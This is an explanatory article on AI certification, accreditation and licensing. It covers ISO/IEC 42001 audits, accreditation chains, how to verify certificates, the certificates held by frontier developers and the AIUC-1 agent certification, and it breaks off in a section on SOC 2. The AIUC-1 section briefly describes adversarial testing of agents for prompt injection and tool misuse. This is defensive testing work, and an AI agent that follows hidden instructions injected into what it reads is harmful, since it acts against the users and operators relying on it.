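# Accreditation, certification and licensing of AI: what exists, who issues it, and whether it covers the safety of general-purpose models

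## What certification, accreditation and licensing mean

Conformity assessment means checking whether something meets written requirements. Laboratories test toasters, inspectors examine lifts and auditors review factories' quality records, and then someone signs a statement that the requirements are met. AI companies and their products are now assessed in the same way. A developer can collect certificates, marks, registrations and government approvals, each issued by a different body against different requirements. People use these names loosely, although each has a fairly fixed meaning, and a buyer who confuses them will usually think a document proves more than it does.

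Standards writers designed most certification, accreditation and licensing schemes for organizations and for products with a known use. But much of the worry about AI safety concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. A genuine approval may therefore have no bearing on whether such a model is safe.

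### Five words and one hiring tool

The reference vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint standard *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", though the result can also be that they are not.

ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. For example, an independent auditor might examine how a company that sells software for ranking job applicants runs its AI work, then state in writing that the company meets a named standard.

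Accreditation means that a second body has examined the auditing firm and formally recognized it as competent and impartial. The software company cannot get this recognition for its ranking tool, so an advertisement for an "accredited" hiring tool misuses the word.

If the law forbids selling such software without a ministry's permission, that permission is a license. Registration means that the tool or its maker appears on an official list. Registering may require only a form and a fee or a full review, and readers can't tell which from the word "registration" alone.

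Accountants and software buyers use "attestation" to mean a practitioner's signed report on whether a company's claims are accurate or its controls are sound. A common example is the SOC 2 report, which covers security controls, among other things. ISO and IEC use the word more broadly, for issuing any statement of conformity, including a company's statement about itself. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces their wording, along with the caution that the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

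### First, second and third parties

Who does the checking matters as much as what the result is called. A first-party assessment is done by the organization that provides the thing being assessed, such as a company testing its own hiring software. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a bank trying the software before buying it. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in it.

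In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, even an outside consultant does first-party work when acting on the developer's behalf and under its control. Investors in the product also count as first parties, so a test by a separate company that owns shares in the developer is not independent. Government purchasing offices and consumer-protection regulators are listed as examples of second parties because they represent users.

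A third-party certifier normally charges the company it audits, which is one reason the rules emphasize impartiality so heavily.

### From standards writer to certificate holder

An accredited certificate involves a standards writer, an accreditation body, a certification body and the company that receives it. BSI, a firm that audits organizations worldwide and is also the United Kingdom's national standards body, is a well-documented example.

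ISO and IEC's 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews by which an organization runs its AI work. ISO does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. A company that calls itself "ISO-certified" can only mean that another firm audited it against an ISO standard.

Certifiers have their own rules. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that audit management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006, added in July 2025, supplements it for bodies that audit AI management systems, because their auditors need specialized knowledge of matters like data quality and transparency (ISO/IEC, 2025).

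Accreditation bodies hold the certifiers to these rules. Britain's only accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), a private non-profit that the government appointed under 2009 regulations. The Department for Business and Trade's guidance page, *Accreditation*, describes this work as "checking the checkers". The Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA) does the same work in the Netherlands, as does the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States.

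Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against the standard ISO/IEC 17011. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), a worldwide association, runs the arrangement under which they recognize each other's work. It took over that role from two older federations on January 1, 2026.

RvA was the first of three bodies to accredit BSI for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI announced that accreditation in December 2024 (BSI, 2024). UKAS accredited BSI in November 2025, after a pilot program and what UKAS describes as a detailed assessment of BSI's technical capability and management system. ANAB followed in March 2026, making BSI the first certifier to hold all three accreditations (BSI, 2026).

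RvA acted seven months before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006. Sartoretto reports in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* that the Standards Council of Canada also acted early, accrediting its first certifier, MHM Advisory, based on a draft and then starting to move the firm to the final text. Accreditations for the same standard may therefore rest on somewhat different requirements, depending on their dates.

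A buyer should not read BSI's three accreditations as three times the assurance. UKAS explains that, under the mutual recognition arrangements, other signatories accept its accredited certificates as technically equivalent, on the principle "Accredited once, accepted everywhere". BSI's explanation for holding several is mostly about markets, with ANAB's accreditation meant to give American customers confidence. Governments can also have preferences. Apart from some international agreements, the British government recognizes only UKAS accreditation for organizations operating in the United Kingdom.

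The chain ends with a company such as Accelleo, which supplies AI to the British defense sector. According to BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026), the auditors assessed its AI governance, risk management and project delivery practices. The certificate covers advisory services, proprietary and commercial AI technologies, and computing infrastructure in the United Kingdom. The technologies therefore fall within the scope of the management system that BSI audited, but BSI does not report having tested them.

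Certifiers do not have to be accredited, and ISO points out that an unaccredited one is not necessarily disreputable. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warns against cheap certificates from unaccredited firms, and BSI (2025) writes of a possible "wild west" of unchecked providers. Both sell accredited certification, so they benefit from this warning, but they are right that nobody independent has checked an unaccredited certifier's competence. In Britain, a firm that falsely suggests it holds official accreditation may be committing an offense.

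Accreditation does not guarantee good work either. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, UKAS calls its accreditation an indication of integrity and competence, but does not promise that a certifier will maintain any particular level of performance.

Even people in the field mix up these terms. UKAS's chief executive welcomed the BSI decision as "Accreditation to ISO/IEC 42001". Strictly, UKAS accredited BSI under ISO/IEC 17021-1 to certify other organizations against ISO/IEC 42001. An AI developer that claims to be "accredited to ISO/IEC 42001" most likely holds a certificate, and readers can ask who issued the certificate and who accredited the issuer.

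### What the standards writers can impose

None of the main standards bodies can order a company to do anything. Their standards gain force when a legislature, regulator or customer refers to them.

The international standards committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, founded in 2017, with the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. National standards bodies vote on its drafts, and an international standard needs approval from at least 75% of those voting. The committee wrote both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006. Its work on testing AI itself is less advanced. In June 2026, ISO's project list showed that a guide to designing assessment schemes for AI systems was still a draft, and that a document on red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) was at an early stage.

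CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a committee that two European standards organizations set up in June 2021, has a much more direct legal role. It drafts standards that the European Commission requests to support the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. The Commission reviews each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonized standard with full legal effect. A product that complies with the standard then has a presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this leaves public authorities with the burden of disproving conformity. Companies may show that they comply in another way, but they lose the presumption.

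The first standard to complete this route for the AI Act was EN 18286, which covers quality management for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it took effect as a harmonized standard on October 14, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. Private organizations thus draft text with legal consequences, and in November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in the drafting, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

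The Commission's requests to the committee concern high-risk systems. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

ETSI, whose background is in telecommunications, is the third recognized European standards organization. Its texts can gain the same legal effect, but only if the Commission requests and cites them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary for companies unless a statute or contract requires it. IEEE is a professional association of engineers that writes standards but has no public authority. Both IEEE and ETSI follow SC 42's work as liaison organizations.

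### Five things an assessor can examine

An assessment of AI may cover an organization's management, a product, a model, a person or another assessor. For most of these, ISO and IEC have a separate standard for the assessor. For example, the training and certification company TRECCERT certifies people as lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, and ANAB accredited the company under a standard for certifying people.

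| Object | Example | Standard for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| An organization's management | BSI's audit of Accelleo | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
| A product | A hiring tool, complete with its interface and filters | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| A model | The language model inside the hiring tool | None specific to models; ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories in general |
| A person | A lead auditor with a TRECCERT certificate | ISO/IEC 17024 |
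| An assessor | UKAS's accreditation of BSI | ISO/IEC 17011 |

The most common mistake is to apply a verdict from the first row to the second. UKAS (2020) describes ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, as applicable to every organization, whatever its type, size or product. Such a general standard cannot contain tests for a particular product. ISO/IEC 42001 is narrower but has the same limit. An auditor can find that a company assesses its risks, records them and assigns someone to each, even though the tool ranks applicants badly.

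The Canadian pilot program therefore ran one track for organizations, under the rules for management systems, and another for AI products and services, under the rules for product certification. One lesson was that ISO/IEC 42001 is intentionally general, so organizations in higher-risk settings should combine it with a sector scheme that has testable criteria, as the food and forestry industries do.

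Testing a product also differs from testing the model inside it. Someone who tests the hiring tool sees the model through the maker's instructions and filters, and with only the data and controls the maker has given it. If a developer puts the same model into an agent that can run code or make payments, the earlier result provides little information about the new product. Likewise, a model that behaved well in a laboratory can end up in a product that feeds it bad data or gives it powers nobody tested.

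An AI system is much easier to assess when it has a stated purpose. The maker of a hiring tool names the jobs, countries and kinds of applicant it is for, so the tester can measure errors and compare groups of applicants within those limits. A general-purpose model has no such limits, so its tester has to choose which of many possible uses and misuses to try, and a good result holds only for those. EU law reflects this difference. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

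### Three questions for any approval

What did the assessor examine? Against what requirements? And what happens to a company that goes without?

Accelleo is certified against ISO/IEC 42001 for its management of AI, within the certificate's scope. The choice of standard matters because two standards can cover the same object and still not substitute for each other. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both deal with how an organization manages its AI. The Commission asked for the new European standard because it found that the international one's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. BSI also tells customers that ISO/IEC 42001 does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation.

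The third answer varies most. No general rule requires AI developers to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, though a particular customer or industry may require one. A provider that does not follow EN 18286 can still sell a high-risk system in the EU if it meets the AI Act's requirements in another way, but it must show that it does so without the benefit of the presumption of conformity. Where the law requires a license, a company may not proceed without one.

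## Getting and checking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft hold certificates to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, as do smaller companies that build on their models. A company gets a certificate by passing a two-stage audit, then has yearly checks and a renewal after three years. Checking a certificate is much quicker, but it requires knowing where to look and what the auditors were trying to establish.

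### What the standard requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same outline as ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Suppose a company called Pellworth sells software that ranks job applicants. Under clause 4, Pellworth identifies whom its software affects, determines whether it is a developer, provider or user of AI, and sets the boundaries of its management system. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning duties. Clause 6 covers planning, and clause 7 covers staff, skills and records. Under clause 8, Pellworth carries out its plans and repeats its assessments at intervals or after significant changes. Clause 9 requires it to monitor the results, audit itself and have management review the findings, and clause 10 requires it to correct failures and keep improving the system.

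The planning clause requires two assessments. The AI risk assessment covers whatever might keep Pellworth from meeting its objectives for AI, such as a change in applicants' data that makes the rankings unreliable. The AI system impact assessment covers what Pellworth's software could do to individuals, groups and society, both in its intended use and under foreseeable misuse. The possibility that older applicants might lose interviews because of the rankings belongs in the impact assessment, and Pellworth then has to take the result into account when it assesses risk.

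After assessing its risks, Pellworth chooses controls, which are measures such as recording where training data came from. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a help page from 365agents, which sells AI voice agents. The groups are policies, internal organization, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and relationships with third parties and customers.

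Pellworth doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It compares its own choices with the annex and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives reasons for including or leaving out each one. A company that buys its model ready-made might leave out some controls on training data. Pellworth can also add its own controls. Google Cloud's customer page *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two certified companies may therefore run quite different controls, and a buyer can see the difference only in their statements of applicability.

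### From application to certificate

Certifiers work under the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the AI-specific rules in ISO/IEC 42006. An April 2026 checklist from India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, reproduces much of the text of both.

Pellworth begins by proposing a scope and telling the certifier about its sites, outsourced work, legal obligations and any consultants who helped it prepare. It has some freedom in choosing the scope and could, for instance, include the ranking software but leave out a chatbot that it also sells. But the certifier must make sure that the scope covers all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, so Pellworth probably couldn't include the office that sells the ranking software and exclude the team that trains it.

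The certifier then asks whether Pellworth intends to withhold anything confidential. The examples in NABCB's checklist include source code and raw data. If the certifier decides it can't audit the system adequately without the withheld material, the audit has to wait until Pellworth grants access. Otherwise, the auditors may never see the code.

In stage 1, the auditors mostly read documents to see how Pellworth has designed its management system, including its AI policy and risk assessment, and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2, the main audit. The certifier reviews their report before going ahead. Serious gaps can delay or cancel stage 2.

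In stage 2 the auditors check whether Pellworth does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and read records. They might pick three recent releases of the ranking software and ask for the risk assessment, test results and approval for each. They look only at a sample, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to tell the client so at the closing meeting and in their report.

An auditor who finds that Pellworth has not met a requirement records a nonconformity and the evidence for it, but must not suggest its cause or a solution. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. Never having carried out an impact assessment might be major, while one missing signature would normally be minor. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that Pellworth has corrected every major nonconformity, but it only has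 to accept Pellworth's plan for correcting minor ones. A company can therefore hold a new certificate with known minor nonconformities. If the certifier can't verify the major corrections within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to carry out stage 2 again.

Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision, and the three-year cycle starts on that date. The certifier must return for a surveillance audit within 12 months of the decision, and at least once in each calendar year except renewal years. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 "with no findings". Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system, so "no findings" means the auditors recorded no problems in the parts they examined that year.

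The renewal audit takes place in the third year and covers the whole management system again. If the certificate expires before the renewal is complete, the company has six months to finish the outstanding work. After that, it needs at least a new stage 2 audit. The certifier can also suspend a certificate, for example if the company keeps failing to meet requirements or refuses a surveillance audit. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, and if the company doesn't fix the problem in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

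Between audits, the company must promptly report changes that could affect whether its management system still meets the standard. The examples NABCB reproduces include new owners, key staff or sites, a different scope of operations and major changes to the management system's processes, but not the release of a new model. The certifier must adapt its surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems, so it may well consider a new model at its next visit. Still, a frontier developer could release several models between two audits without triggering an extra one.

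### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for certifiers

ISO/IEC 17021-1 leaves certifiers to define what an auditor in a particular field needs to know. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO sells for 159 Swiss francs, specifies what AI auditors need to know.

Each auditor needs a university-level education, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. The auditor must also have completed 24 hours of training and, within the previous five years, at least ten audit days or three management-system audits. Team leaders need more experience. During a transition that can last until the end of 2027, three information-security audits may count in place of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

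One year of AI-related work is little experience for someone who may audit a frontier developer. The rules partly make up for this by requiring that the audit team's members collectively understand machine learning, data quality and bias, and can trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system. The competence clauses in NABCB's checklist do not require experience in testing models for dangerous capabilities.

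The ban on consulting is stricter than the competence rules. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, recommend specific solutions, or carry out a client's internal audits under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". It may teach a public course if the course contains only generic, publicly available information, and it may hold a preliminary meeting to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready. An individual who has advised a client would normally have to wait two years before auditing it.

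Certifiers also can't outsource ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another firm, although they can hire individual auditors on contract. They must carry insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. The required cover is only for damage that arises when an organization fails to meet ISO/IEC 42001 during certification. It is not product liability cover, so an applicant whom Pellworth's software ranked unfairly should not expect the certifier to accept liability for the software.

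### How many days an audit takes

A certifier that wanted to win clients could offer a shorter and cheaper audit. To prevent this, Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 sets binding rules on audit time. Annex B gives examples of the calculation, according to the table of contents that ISO/IEC (2025) published. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from a firm that performs these audits, gives figures that it attributes to the standard. They depend on how many people do work that the AI management system covers, and on the company's role. An "AI producer" is responsible for the full life cycle of products that use AI, from design to deployment. These are some of Sensiba's figures, in auditor days:

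| People in scope | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Pellworth has 40 people who work full time on the ranking software or on managing its risks. Another 12, in IT, security and legal, each spend a quarter of their time on this work, which adds the equivalent of 3 full-time people. Four half-time contractors add 2 more. The total is 40 + 3 + 2 = 45, the top of the 26–45 band.

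If Pellworth were only a producer, it would need 8.5 auditor days. But its support staff also use an AI assistant that falls within the scope, so it has several roles and needs 11.5 days, or just under six days each for two auditors. With one more full-time employee in scope, it would need 13. Sensiba adds that a company can instead base its estimate on the role that takes longest, which would bring Pellworth back to 8.5 days. Pellworth should ask which method its certifier uses.

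The final number also depends on factors such as how many sites the company has, how much it outsources and how complex it is. It includes time for writing the report, but reviewing the correction of nonconformities takes extra time. Sharing the work among more auditors does not reduce the total.

Audit time grows much more slowly than the number of people in scope. By Sensiba's figures, for a company with several roles, an audit covering 175 people takes only about 2.7 times as long as one covering ten. In eleven and a half days, auditors can follow a number of decisions through Pellworth's records, but they would have little time to test the ranking software independently. The rules on gathering evidence mention only interviews, observation and document review, although auditors may use other methods.

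### Checking a certificate step by step

The software company Automation Anywhere has published its certificate, A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), which makes a convenient example.

1. Find the certificate itself. Companies often keep it in an online "trust center", sometimes behind a request form. A press release or a badge on a website will not do, because the details that matter are on the certificate. Check that the legal name matches the company in the contract, in this case Automation Anywhere, Inc.

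2. Identify the certifier and confirm the certificate with it. A certifier must tell people who ask whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, except in unusual cases such as a security concern. Some have searchable directories, such as Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*. A-LIGN invites readers to contact it. Its certificate misprints the number of the standard for certifiers as "ISO/IEC 170201-1", a reminder that the look of a document is a poor test of whether it is genuine.

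3. Find out who accredited the certifier, and for what. The text of A-LIGN's certificate refers to an accreditation mark but names no accreditation body, so a reader would have to recognize the logo or ask. Then look up the certifier in the accreditation body's own directory. The entry should mention ISO/IEC 42001, since a firm may have accreditation for information security and not for AI.

4. Look for a register entry. IAF CertSearch, an international database named after one of the two federations that Global Accreditation Cooperation replaced, lists certificates from many certifiers. Google Cloud sends customers there for its own. A missing entry does not prove that a certificate is false, but it is a good reason to write to the certifier.

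5. Read the scope statement word for word. Automation Anywhere's covers "All AI based automation software products, service platforms and solutions" that it delivers to customers. This includes its own models and models that it reaches through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A-LIGN audited how Automation Anywhere manages its use of those outside models, and not how their developers built them.

6. Look for what is missing. The certificate gives one location, in San Jose, California, and lists some departments, including legal, procurement and customer support, only as "Restricted Inclusions". It also gives the version of the statement of applicability, 1.2, dated June 4, 2025. A buyer should ask for that version, because it shows which controls the company left out. The certificate gives the company's roles as AI provider and AI user, although the scope includes models of its own making. A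 buyer could reasonably ask why it does not also count as a producer, since this affects the length of the audit.

7. Check the dates. This certificate runs from October 21, 2025 to October 21, 2028. A date in the future does not rule out a suspension, so the buyer should also ask the certifier about the current status and the latest surveillance audit.

### The frontier developers' certificates

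Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025. The issuer was Schellman, which is accredited by ANAB, the American accreditation body. The announcement describes the scope only as "our AI management system" and refers readers to Anthropic's Trust Center for the certificate. Anthropic also lists the certificate in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and covers consumer products in a separate article.

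Anthropic is also listed in the STAR Registry, a public list run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The entry, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), is dated October 21, 2025, nine months after Anthropic announced the certificate. That is the date the entry was created or renewed, so it doesn't show when the certificate expires.

Microsoft's pages list different services as certified to ISO/IEC 42001. One announcement lists Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, which offers models from Microsoft and other companies. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version. A customer should check which certificate applies to the service it is buying.

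OpenAI is the exception. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on July 28, shows which of its business products fall under SOC 2 and under standards for information security and privacy, but does not list ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may still have a certificate, so a buyer who needs one should ask.

| Company | What it lists as covered | Certifier and accreditation body, where given |
|---|---|---|
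| Anthropic | "Our AI management system"; a credential for its commercial products | Schellman, accredited by ANAB |
| Microsoft (Azure and security) | Azure AI Foundry Models, "including Azure OpenAI models"; Microsoft Security Copilot | Mastermind, accredited by the International Accreditation Service |
| Microsoft (office software) | Microsoft 365 Copilot; Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | See the certificate on Microsoft's Service Trust Portal |
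| Google | Google Cloud Platform; Google Workspace; the Gemini app | See the certificate on IAF CertSearch |
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock; Amazon Q Business; Amazon Textract; Amazon Transcribe | Schellman, accredited by ANAB |
| OpenAI | No ISO/IEC 42001 entry in its July 2026 list | — |

These are the companies' own descriptions, and the wording on the certificates may be narrower. The descriptions name services, not specific model versions. Amazon Bedrock, for example, offers models from several developers, and the selection changes, so a reader can't tell from the name which models it offered when Schellman audited it.

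OpenAI's models also appear in the scope of Microsoft's certificate. Microsoft claims the certification shows that Azure AI Foundry Models, including the Azure OpenAI models, are "validated by an independent third party". This overstates what an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can show, because Mastermind assessed how Microsoft manages the service that offers these models. AWS is more careful. Its customer FAQ, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, describes the certificate as covering "the AWS AI management process over a specified scope of services".

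### Why a certificate sets no pass mark for a model

According to ISO/IEC 42006, stage 2 should establish that the management system works and that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The auditors also check that the client has identified the controls it needs "based on the risk assessment", which the client does itself, and has achieved the objectives it set for its AI management system.

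ISO/IEC 42001 works the same way. Under clause 6, a company sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The Annex A control on testing requires the company to specify how it will verify and validate an AI system and by what criteria, but gives no figures. Pellworth might decide that its software may not favor men over women by more than 2 percentage points, while a competitor allows 10, and both could be certified. Likewise, two frontier developers could set different limits on how much help with a biological weapon a model may give before it needs extra safeguards, and an auditor would hold each to its own limit.

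The certifier must make sure that the client's risk assessment "adequately reflects its activities", so a frontier developer that ignored misuse altogether should get a nonconformity. But "adequately" leaves a lot to the judgment of auditors who may have only a year of AI-related experience.

Certifiers state the limits of certification on the certificates themselves. A-LIGN's certificate states that it "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to state that it does not authorize the labeling of products, processes or services. EY CertifyPoint goes further in its *Certificate* (2026) for Google's cloud business, declining to give "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". That certificate is for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, but the reason given, that auditors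 work from samples, applies equally to ISO/IEC 42001.

Companies that sell or hold these certificates argue that management still matters for safety. Sensiba says the audit examines how a company maintains risk management, accountability, fairness and safety, among other things. Anaplan, a software company that promotes the standard, says any vendor can claim to be transparent and accountable, but an accredited auditor looks at how the company actually develops, deploys and monitors its AI. Anthropic lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the things its certificate validates.

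This argument has considerable merit. A test result describes one version of a model, while a working management system should also catch problems in later versions. Many failures also have mundane causes, such as a test that nobody ran or a complaint that nobody read, and an auditor has a fair chance of finding these in the records. Good management helps much less if the company's tests are poor or if nobody yet knows how to measure the danger, and both are real possibilities with frontier models. A buyer who wants evidence of how a product behaves needs test results or a certificate from a scheme that tests products.

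### Claims that are easy to misread

The term "ISO-accredited" is always wrong, because ISO does not accredit anyone. Microsoft, for example, describes Mastermind as "an ISO-accredited certification body by the International Accreditation Service". This error is harmless because the Service did accredit Mastermind, but in other cases the term could hide a certifier's lack of any accreditation.

An employer may have no certified management system even if several of its staff hold personal badges such as "ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor".

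"Aligned with ISO/IEC 42001", "compliant with" and "ready for" are usually a company's statements about itself. They may be true, and a small company might sensibly follow the standard without paying for an audit, but the reader has only the company's word for it. Such phrases can also appear beside audited results. Anthropic's list of "compliance credentials" includes its ISO certificates and, as a separate item, a "HIPAA-ready configuration" (HIPAA is a US law on health information). "Ready" there describes how a customer can set up the product and is not a certificate.

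A company is not certified just because it runs on a certified cloud service, although some companies suggest that this covers them. AWS tells its customers that they are "not automatically certified by association", though its certificate may make their own easier to get. Microsoft lets customers use its certificate in their own assessment, but they have to hire an assessor to examine their own controls and how they have set up Copilot.

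Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a company may not put a certification logo on a product. It may state on the packaging or in accompanying information that its management system is certified, if it names the standard and the certifier and doesn't imply that the product is certified. If a company breaks these rules, the certifier must act, up to withdrawing the certificate. A buyer who sees a certification logo on a product can report it to the certifier.

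Some consultancies offer to get a company certified very quickly. E Com Security Solutions advertises help with the entire process, from the first assessment through both audit stages, as "typically completed within 2 weeks", and says every client it has guided passed on the first attempt. A company that already ran its AI carefully might manage this, but after two weeks most others would have very few records to show that their management system works. Pellworth's audit alone would take two auditors more than one working week. A buyer can ask a supplier certified this quickly when it held its first internal audit and management review, and how long the system had been running before stage 2 began.

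## Certifying an AI product or agent by testing it

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor mostly reads records and interviews staff. In some newer schemes, testers also try to make the product fail. The best documented of these is AIUC-1, a voluntary certificate for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or editing code. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched it in 2025. AIUC also insures agents, which gives some companies a reason to get certified.

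### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 applies to a particular agent, not the whole company that makes it. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's sales listing, lists 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. AIUC updates the standard quarterly, so a buyer should ask which release an agent was certified against.

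Some controls are paperwork, such as a plan for handling AI failures or a record of who approved a change. Others are technical, such as limits on the tools an agent may use. Several call for an outside party to test whether the agent produces harmful content, strays from its job, makes up facts or misuses its tools.

Some controls that a buyer might expect to be mandatory are optional. In its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC lists the controls on human intervention and on reviewing high-risk outputs as optional. Human approval of sensitive actions is a "supplemental" control. A certified agent may therefore be able to make payments without human approval. A buyer who wants these controls can ask which ones the company adopted.

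### Who tests and who signs

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that typically takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC compares the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
2. AIUC helps the company close the gaps, which can include updating policies and adding technical measures.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with realistic threats and records how it behaves.
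4. An outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. It repeats the technical tests at least quarterly, and the full assessment takes place once a year.

Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first authorized auditor. BSI offers an audit of a company's policies, processes and operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas a body such as UKAS or ANAB would normally do so, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

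The tests are much more extensive than anything ISO/IEC 42001 requires. KPMG (2026) reports that one of its own products, aIQ Capture, went through more than 900 technical tests, which covered made-up answers, high-risk subjects, unsafe content and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. KPMG did not report how many the product passed. Sensiba advertises "thousands of adversarial prompts" and says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. These numbers are hard to compare because one test might use several prompts, and they are of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what counted as a failure.

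The division of work gives AIUC a conflict of interest, because it helps companies prepare and then tests them and issues their certificates. A certifier working under ISO/IEC 42006 may not advise a client on the management system it will audit. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an independent assessor, which is a fair description of its role. Its chief executive, Avani Desai, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that if a firm helped design the controls it evaluates, "its objectivity deserves scrutiny". She was writing about frontier developers, but the argument also applies to AIUC.

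Zeltser is more worried that AIUC also writes the standard and sells the insurance. He compares this with credit rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. This gives them an incentive to test well, but only for agents AIUC insures and losses its policies cover.

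### Who holds the certificate, and what the sellers claim

At least seven companies hold an AIUC-1 certificate. KPMG lists itself, Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as holders. The other two are Fieldguide (Bramwell, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026) and BlackLine, which announced its certificate on November 18 (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). Fieldguide called itself the first certified AI platform in audit and advisory, KPMG the first of the Big Four accounting firms, and BlackLine the first "agentic financial operations platform". All three claims can be true, but being first in a narrow category is not evidence that a product is safer.

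Most of the public information about AIUC-1 comes from companies that sell it, audit against it or hold it. Sensiba, which sells the audits, calls it the "most technically grounded certification available for AI agents today". The descriptions of who does what are probably reliable, because AIUC and its auditors largely agree on them. But to check the claims about quality, a buyer would need to know how often certified agents fail in use compared with similar uncertified agents.

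The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 to its public STAR Registry on June 30, which should make certificate holders easier to find. But the Alliance helped develop AIUC-1, so the listing is not an independent endorsement.

### SOC 2 and the accountants' joint offering

Business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, which licensed independent accountants use to assess controls over an organization's information systems (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). Every SOC 2 report covers security, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The accountant gives an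 opinion and describes any exceptions, so a buyer has to read the report, not just confirm that it exists.

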